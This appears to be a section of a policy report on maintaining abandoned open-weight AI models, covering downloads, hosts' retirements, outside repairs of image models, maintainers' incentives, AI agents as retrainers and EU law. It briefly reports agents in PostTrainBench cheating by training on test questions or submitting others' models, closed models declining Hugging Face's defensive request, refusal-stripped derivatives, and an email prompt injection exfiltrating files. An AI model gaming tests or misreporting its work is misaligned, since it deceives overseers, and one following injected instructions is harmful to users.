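DeepSeek's own update also had trouble reaching people. By May 2026, the original R1 had 24.8 million downloads and the update, R1-0528, had 8.8 million, according to Lambert and Brand's lists. The original had a four-month head start and much more publicity, but programs that request it by name also keep getting the older weights.

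### Do people replace a model or maintain it?

The cases so far mostly support the idea that users replace an abandoned model instead of maintaining it. Researchers, who can choose a new model for each project, have switched on a large scale. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers from 2026 that relied on a single model family. Among those that used an open-weight family, 49.9% used Qwen, and 60.5% used Chinese models overall. Llama and all other non-Chinese open models made up the remaining 39.5%.

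Hosting companies decide for many other users when to stop using a model. Databricks, which runs models for businesses, retired Llama 3.1 405B from one of its services in February 2026 and recommended OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b instead. That model has less than a third as many weights and comes from a different developer, so a customer would have to retest every application.

*Planned model deprecations on Workers AI* (2026), from the network company Cloudflare, announced that the company would remove several Llama 3 and 3.1 models from its service on 30 May to make room for newer ones. On the same day, it would start sending requests for Kimi K2.5 to Kimi K2.6 automatically. Customers got the newer Kimi model without doing anything, much as Debian's users got LibreOffice, although K2.6 cost more. Cloudflare named no such successor for the small Llama 3 models it was dropping, so their users had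 to choose another model and change their programs.

A host could deliver a repaired version of an abandoned model in the same way, but in these examples the hosts moved people to other models.

The idea leaves out a third group of users, who neither replace nor maintain the old model. Llama 3.1 8B does a narrow job such as sorting customer complaints as well today as it did in 2024, and a company that has tested it has little reason to switch. The 25 million downloads a month probably include many by such users. An undiscovered safety fault would affect them most, because they have stopped looking for new versions.

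### Image models that outsiders kept repairing

The best counter-examples are image models, most clearly Stable Diffusion. Version 1.5 often drew distorted faces, especially small ones. It composes a picture in a compressed form, in which each number represents a block of pixels, so a face in the background gets very little detail. A developer called Bingsu published small models that find the faces and hands in a finished picture. An add-on called ADetailer then enlarges each one, uses the image model to redraw it at the larger size, and pastes it back.

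ADetailer repairs a fault without changing the image model's weights, and it was very widely adopted. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking for all years, which counts only downloads in a model's first year, Bingsu's detectors tie for first with Google's BERT at 2.9%. Lvmin Zhang, whose ControlNet lets people guide a picture with a sketch or a pose, accounts for another 4.7% under the name lllyasviel. OrangeMixs, a hobbyist's collection of merged anime-style image models, was the most frequently updated of the hundred popular models that Castaño and colleagues examined, with 185 commits.

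Outsiders have corrected weights as well. Stability AI's SDXL, an image model from 2023, has a part called the decoder that turns the compressed picture into pixels. When people ran it with 16-bit numbers to save memory, some of the decoder's calculations went above 65,504, the largest value the usual 16-bit format can hold, and the picture came out black. The programmer Ollin Boer Bohan trained the decoder further so that it used smaller numbers internally but produced almost the same pictures. He published it as a separate file that people could swap into SDXL and any existing derivative that had kept the standard decoder.

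Some derivatives of SDXL became projects in their own right. Pony Diffusion V6, from January 2024, changed the model so much that adapters made for SDXL often worked badly with it, and people made thousands of new ones for Pony. It was a successful fork by most standards. But its developer built version 7 on AuraFlow, a different company's model, instead of SDXL.

Several things make image models easier to keep in use than language models. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has only about a billion weights, so a hobbyist can train an adapter for it on a home computer in an hour or so. Image models also go out of date more slowly than models that people ask about current events. Users of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have collected adapters for particular styles and characters that only work with that model, and they would lose the use of them if they switched. They can also spot faults such as a black picture or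 a face with three eyes immediately, without testing the model on hundreds of prompts.

That last advantage doesn't extend to faults that harm someone other than the user. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the image dataset used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. It advised people to stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safeguards. Researchers had already shown that further training could make Stable Diffusion much less able to produce nudity. Yet the copies that replaced Runway's page offered the original weights, and the people who had fixed the faces and the black pictures mostly didn't work on this problem.

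## Who would maintain an abandoned model, and does anyone have to?

Many organisations earn money or reputation from open-weight models that other people made, but few would gain anything by correcting how an old one behaves. The closest examples of outside maintenance are one-off repairs. European law gives most duties to a model's developer and to companies that sell products built on the model. If the developer disappears, its duties don't pass to anyone else.

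### What each candidate gains

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write that publishing weights moves the ability to reduce a model's risks from the developer to the people who distribute, adapt and use it. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with GLM's developer, Zhipu, which uses the name Z.AI internationally. The table lists who might maintain a model once its developer has gone.

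| Candidate | What it gains from open models | What it does for other developers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Model hubs | Visitors and paying business customers | Store files and scan them for hidden code |
| Runtime projects | Users, and sponsors who need the software | Support new models and chips, correct templates |
| Cloud hosts | A fee for each token | Run models, add filters, retire old models |
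| Chip makers | Chip sales | Tune models to their own hardware |
| Companies that sell support | Subscriptions and consulting fees | Test and package models for customers |
| Research institutes | Publications and public funding | Invent and test methods of repair |
| Foundations | Donations and membership fees | Host code, own trademarks, write licences |
| Volunteers | A model that suits them, and a reputation | Quantise, merge and fine-tune |

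Hugging Face, the biggest distributor of open models, already pays for one kind of maintenance. The team behind llama.cpp, a runtime for these models, joined the company in February 2026. Red Hat and SUSE similarly employed LibreOffice's programmers, but the llama.cpp team maintains only the software that runs a model, not the model's answers.

Even packaging depends on very few people. *Open weights are not open source*, a volunteer's blog post, describes an attempt to quantise small helper models that Google released for Gemma 4. These models speed Gemma up by guessing several tokens ahead for the larger model to check. The main version of llama.cpp couldn't convert them, so the volunteer had to find an unfinished branch of a fork. The calibration step, which normally limits quality loss, crashed. The conversion tool also wrote the names of the volunteer's private folders into the file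 meant for publication. When the post appeared, Hugging Face had about four quantised versions of these models, including the volunteer's.

Helper models are a niche product, and Gemma itself surely got more attention. But even while Google was still supporting Gemma 4, outsiders had to work out how to run part of it by reading error messages. The volunteer suggests that developers publish their quantisation recipes and keep each model working on one reference runtime. Both would also help whoever maintains the model later.

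The same post criticises Ollama for choosing a user's quantised file and settings without explaining the choice. That control could help with safety, because Ollama could direct new users of an abandoned model to a corrected file.

Cloud hosts and support companies make commitments for fixed periods. Amazon has offered to keep each model on its Bedrock service for at least a year after launch and to give six months' notice before removing it. NVIDIA sells a subscription in which some versions of its software for running models get security fixes for three years. Customers can plan around these dates, but the commitments cover access to the model and the software around it, and neither company promises to correct the output of another developer's model.

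A support company may even prefer that its customers leave an abandoned model. RedMonk points out that a client who relies on IBM's own Granite models is more closely tied to IBM than one who relies on another company's. If an IBM client still using Llama 3.1 found a safety fault, IBM would earn more by moving the client to Granite than by repairing Llama.

Research institutes have the skills to maintain an abandoned model, and they invented most of the repair methods an outsider would use. But researchers get credit for developing new methods and little for applying last year's method to a model every month. The institutes behind Apertus promise regular corrections, but only for their own model.

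A foundation could give maintainers a legal home and act as the project's neutral owner, as the Linux Foundation did for OpenSearch. The Linux Foundation also wrote OpenMDW, a model licence that RedMonk found on 19 NVIDIA models and several from other developers, and submitted a new version to the Open Source Initiative in August 2026. A clear licence makes it easier for outsiders to take over a model, but somebody still has to pay them. The Document Foundation pays programmers from donations, which it gets because millions of people download LibreOffice from its website and know what they are using. Someone who uses an old Qwen model inside another company's app may never have heard of Qwen, and so may not think to donate to its maintainers.

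Volunteers maintain what they use and enjoy, as they did when they repaired image models. With language models, their interests can conflict with safety work. Many popular volunteer derivatives were made to remove refusals, and their makers would see a new refusal as a fault.

Perplexity and Microsoft came closest to taking over another developer's model when they retrained DeepSeek's R1, but neither appears to have kept its version up to date.

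### What the Linux distributions did that nobody does for models

The companies behind the Linux distributions had three advantages when they switched to LibreOffice in 2011. They controlled delivery, employed people who could repair the program, and had customers who expected a working office suite for years. Ubuntu's long-term versions, for example, come with five years of security updates. Red Hat still had to provide an office suite after the programmers left, so it had good reason to pay new ones.

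With open models, no single organisation holds all these advantages. Hubs store a corrected model, volunteers quantise it, and developers of desktop programs decide whether to offer it, but none of them has a customer who pays for all of these steps to work. A cloud host comes closer, because it controls delivery and has paying customers, but it offers dozens of models and can retire one that causes trouble.

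One Linux distribution, Ubuntu, has begun to treat models like other software. In October 2025 its publisher, Canonical, released DeepSeek R1 and a Qwen model as packages that update automatically. If Canonical put corrected weights into such a package, users would get them without doing anything, just as they got LibreOffice. So far, Canonical has promoted the packages for choosing the best version for the user's chip, and has not offered to change the models' behaviour.

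Debian may find this harder because its rules require free software to come with source code. In 2025 one of its developers proposed a vote on whether a model without its training data could count as free, but withdrew the proposal before the vote. If Debian eventually decides that such models aren't free, it will have to exclude most open-weight models from its main collection.

### Betker's argument that open weights lack a business reason

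Nobody will maintain a model for long unless someone has a lasting reason to pay for the work. The AI researcher James Betker doubts that anyone has such a reason even to release new models. In *Open Weight Durability* (September 2026), he writes that large models are extremely expensive to train and that releasing their weights almost certainly doesn't pay for itself at any company.

Betker attributes today's open-weight releases to four temporary conditions: investors are putting too much money into AI, OpenAI and Anthropic are ahead of everyone else, open releases bring prestige, and regulation is lax. He expects a Chinese company whose model beat Claude and GPT to keep the weights private. He also notes that Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead.

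Meta's behaviour since then fits this fairly well. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2. It later gave away the older model. RedMonk quotes a blunt version of the commercial objection from Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

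Betker argues that a company now gains little by giving its weights away, because most models are so similar that the same tools work with all of them. He agrees with the common argument that companies benefited from tools outsiders built for their models, but only as of a few years ago, and gives llama.cpp and low-rank adapters as examples. Even llama.cpp, which began as a tool for Llama, now helps Meta's competitors just as much.

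Betker finds other answers more promising. NVIDIA sells more chips when many people train and run models. Thinking Machines Lab charges customers for further training of open models, though he isn't sure this can make a profit. He also thinks robot makers should publish their weights, since they earn their money from the hardware.

Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, explains why the economics differ from ordinary open-source software. A programmer who contributes to LibreOffice mostly gives time, but training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy that somebody has to pay for. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, thinks Chinese industrial policy may settle the matter. RedMonk mentions an $8 billion Chinese state fund that helps subsidise open-model developers. Betker's list leaves out government support, which could outlast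 an investment boom, although a government can also withdraw it.

The argument about cost is much weaker for maintaining a model than for building a new one. A small fine-tuning run on a model with 70 billion weights costs about $60 in chip time. The difficulty is motive, because the reasons companies release models don't carry over to repairing them. A company gets publicity for topping a ranking, but not for training Llama 3.1 to refuse one more request, and correcting a model doesn't help NVIDIA sell more chips.

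Of Betker's examples, Thinking Machines Lab and the robot makers have the best reasons to maintain old models. A customer who has paid to train a model further may pay again to keep it working. Someone who buys a household robot will expect it to last longer than a chatbot, and the maker can't easily replace the robot's model, because it would have to test every movement again.

If Betker is right and new open models stop coming out, companies that need to run a model on their own computers will have more reason to maintain the old ones, because they will no longer be able to switch to a better one.

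### Can AI agents do the work?

Skilled people are often harder to find than chips, so AI agents that can retrain models might greatly reduce the cost of maintenance. Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* describes a test of this ability. An agent gets a base model with 1 to 4 billion weights, one NVIDIA H100 chip and ten hours. It must improve the model at a particular task, using any data and training method it chooses, without starter code or human help. The score is an average over four base models and seven tests, which cover subjects such as mathematics, programming and health.

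At $2 an hour, the chip costs $20 per attempt. In results published in March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the model developers' own fine-tuned versions. Agents did better on some narrow tasks. One trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to score 89% on a test of using software tools, while Google's own fine-tuned version scored 67%. Agents have become considerably more capable since March, so the average gap is probably smaller now.

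Some agents also cheated, for instance by training on the test questions or submitting a model that somebody else had already fine-tuned. A maintainer who accepted their scores without checking would have published a model that was no better than before or had no clear origin.

Agents have a longer record of repairing ordinary code. In August 2025, in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, automated systems searched 54 million lines of open-source code. They found 54 of the 70 flaws the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. Two months later Google DeepMind reported that its agent CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months. These results are over a year old, and today's agents should be better. They could already help a neglected runtime, or a program like OpenOffice,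 far more than the agents available when IBM's programmers left.

An abandoned model would still need several things that an agent doesn't bring:

1. **Data.** An agent can collect public examples or write new ones, but a safety repair may require thousands of dangerous requests. Closed models often refuse such work. RedMonk recounts that when Hugging Face was under attack, it asked leading closed models for help and they declined because of their safeguards, so it used GLM instead.
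2. **Compute.** The test models have at most 4 billion weights. A model the size of Muse Spark Open needs far more hardware, and somebody has to pay for it.
3. **Testing.** An agent can write and run thousands of tests. People still have to decide which chemistry questions a model should answer, and to check that the agent hasn't tailored the repair to its own tests.
4. **Authority to release.** An agent can't replace the files on Alibaba's page unless Alibaba lets it. At Apache, at least three members of a project's management committee have to approve each release, so a faster supply of patches wouldn't by itself have given OpenOffice's users a new version.

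Agents could take over the adaptive work most easily. The volunteer who struggled with Gemma's helper models read error messages, tried different branches and reran the conversion, all of which coding agents do well. It is also much easier to check whether a conversion works than whether a model has become safe.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

The European Union's main law on software maintenance is the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices. According to OSI's *EU AI Act and CRA*, the Act entered into force on 10 December 2024. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report serious incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

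Under the European Parliament and Council's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), a manufacturer must deal with its product's security flaws for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. It must show buyers the month and year in which this support ends. The law firm CMS's briefing *AI in every product* gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover.

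Lawmakers were more lenient with open-source projects. An "open-source software steward" is an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use and keeps the project viable, but doesn't sell it. It must have a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, in some cases, report flaws and incidents. The European Commission notes that authorities can't fine stewards for breaking the Act. The five-year support period doesn't apply to stewards.

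The Apache Software Foundation and The Document Foundation both seem to fit this description. Under the European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026), a steward that provides only servers must report serious incidents affecting them. One that also provides programmers must also report flaws that attackers are using. On this reading, The Document Foundation, which does more for its users, took on a small extra duty by hiring people to repair LibreOffice. Apache doesn't have that duty because it leaves OpenOffice to volunteers.

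### Whether weights count as a product

The Act defines software as computer code. According to the Commission's draft, code generally means either instructions that a processor can run or source code in a programming language. A file of weights contains only numbers that a runtime uses, so it fits neither description. But the runtime can do nothing useful without the weights, and lawyers at CMS treat a model as a component like any other. Whether weights count as software under the Act is still an open question. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises the final guidance of 27 July, says the Commission may publish separate guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI law.

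Even if weights are software, they may not be open-source software. The Act requires publicly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the program. Kimi K3's licence probably fails the licence requirement because large hosting companies need a separate agreement. DeepSeek's MIT licence meets it, but it isn't clear what would count as the source code for a set of weights. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no consensus on whether standard open-source licences can govern weights. If they can't, a foundation that adopted an abandoned model might not qualify as a steward.

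The table shows the most likely position of each group.

| Who | Likely position under the Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|
| Company that sells an app with a model inside | Manufacturer of the whole app, including the model |
| Company that only sells access to a model on its own servers | Mostly outside the Act |
| Hub that only stores files | No duties for hosting them |
| Volunteer who uploads a free repair | No duties |
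| Foundation that maintains a free model for business use | Steward, if weights count as open-source software |
| Developer that gives away weights | Unsettled |

The Act is also about cybersecurity, which covers only some of a model's faults. If a hidden instruction in an email can make a model send out private files, an attacker can exploit that, and the maker of an email app that uses the model would have to deal with it. A model that explains how to make a poison is dangerous, but the answer doesn't threaten anyone's computer or data, so the Act probably doesn't require a repair.

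The support rules also exempt products that entered the market before 11 December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them after that date. Orrick explains that software enters the market when a company first offers it commercially, and that later downloads of the same version don't count as new releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro is already on the market, so even if weights are a product, it would have no compulsory support period, although people may still be downloading it in 2030.

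A company that makes a substantial modification and sells the result becomes its manufacturer. CMS calls fine-tuning a strong sign of such a modification. That may be right for Harvey's Tenet, a general model adapted for legal work, but it is too broad for fine-tuning that only repairs a model. In Orrick's summary, an update counts as substantial if it changes the product's purpose, significantly alters its security risks or affects its compliance. The Act's preamble exempts security updates that lower the risk without changing the product's purpose. A company could therefore repair and sell an old model without automatically starting a new support period, though this reading is not certain.

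### What the AI Act asks of developers and modifiers

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models directly, whether or not their weights count as software. Its duties for model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, including every version of Llama up to Llama 4, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers have postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, but have not changed the dates for general-purpose models.

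Under the EU AI Act, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties obliges the provider to repair the model. Free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence that demands a separate agreement from large users doesn't qualify for the exemption, so Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open are probably not exempt.

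Providers of the most capable models have stronger duties. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Constantin notes that the open-source exemption doesn't apply to such models. The rule of thumb for training costs shows roughly where this begins. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights for each token, so a model of that kind would reach the threshold after

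10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 104 × 10⁹) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Developers of large models commonly train on about that much text. Above the threshold, a provider must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. These requirements are the closest the Act comes to a duty to maintain a model, but they cover only large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons.

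Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too. The Commission's guidelines suggest that this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. Fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens takes 1/50,000 of that, and even continuing its training on a trillion tokens takes a fifth. If the modifier doesn't know how much computing power the original took, the limit is instead a third of the relevant legal threshold. A modifier who exceeds the limit has duties only for the modification.

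Volunteers and universities can therefore repair a model without taking on its developer's paperwork. But this also means many groups could repair and redistribute an abandoned model without any of them becoming responsible for it.

### When the provider no longer exists

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that is closing down and can no longer comply must warn the authorities beforehand and, as far as possible, its users. It doesn't have to find a successor, publish its source code or set money aside for repairs. An organization no longer counts as a project's steward once it stops supporting the project.

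The AI Act has no rule that passes a provider's duties to anyone else. A provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative in the EU, unless its model is open source and poses no systemic risk. The representative must keep the technical documentation for the authorities for ten years after the model's release, so a record might outlast the developer, but outside maintainers would have no right to see it. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but a company that has dissolved can't carry out the order.

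People harmed by a product may have a claim against someone else. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they weren't careless. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that it will cover open-weight models supplied commercially, including by cloud hosts and companies that offer fine-tuning, but exempt open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. That reading may go too far, because according to the Commission's draft, information and mere source code aren't products under the directive, and a court might put weights in the same category. If the manufacturer no longer exists, an injured person may be able to claim from an importer, and EU countries may set up compensation schemes, though compensation doesn't correct the model.

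Companies that sell products containing the abandoned model have the clearest remaining duty. When such a company discovers a security flaw in a component, the Cyber Resilience Act requires it to tell whoever maintains that component, share any fix it has written, and protect its own product. An abandoned model may have no maintainer to tell, but the company must still protect its customers. It doesn't have to publish its fix for other users of the model. It can also comply by replacing the model, and it may stop fixing the old version of its product if customers get the new version for free and don't have to buy new equipment.
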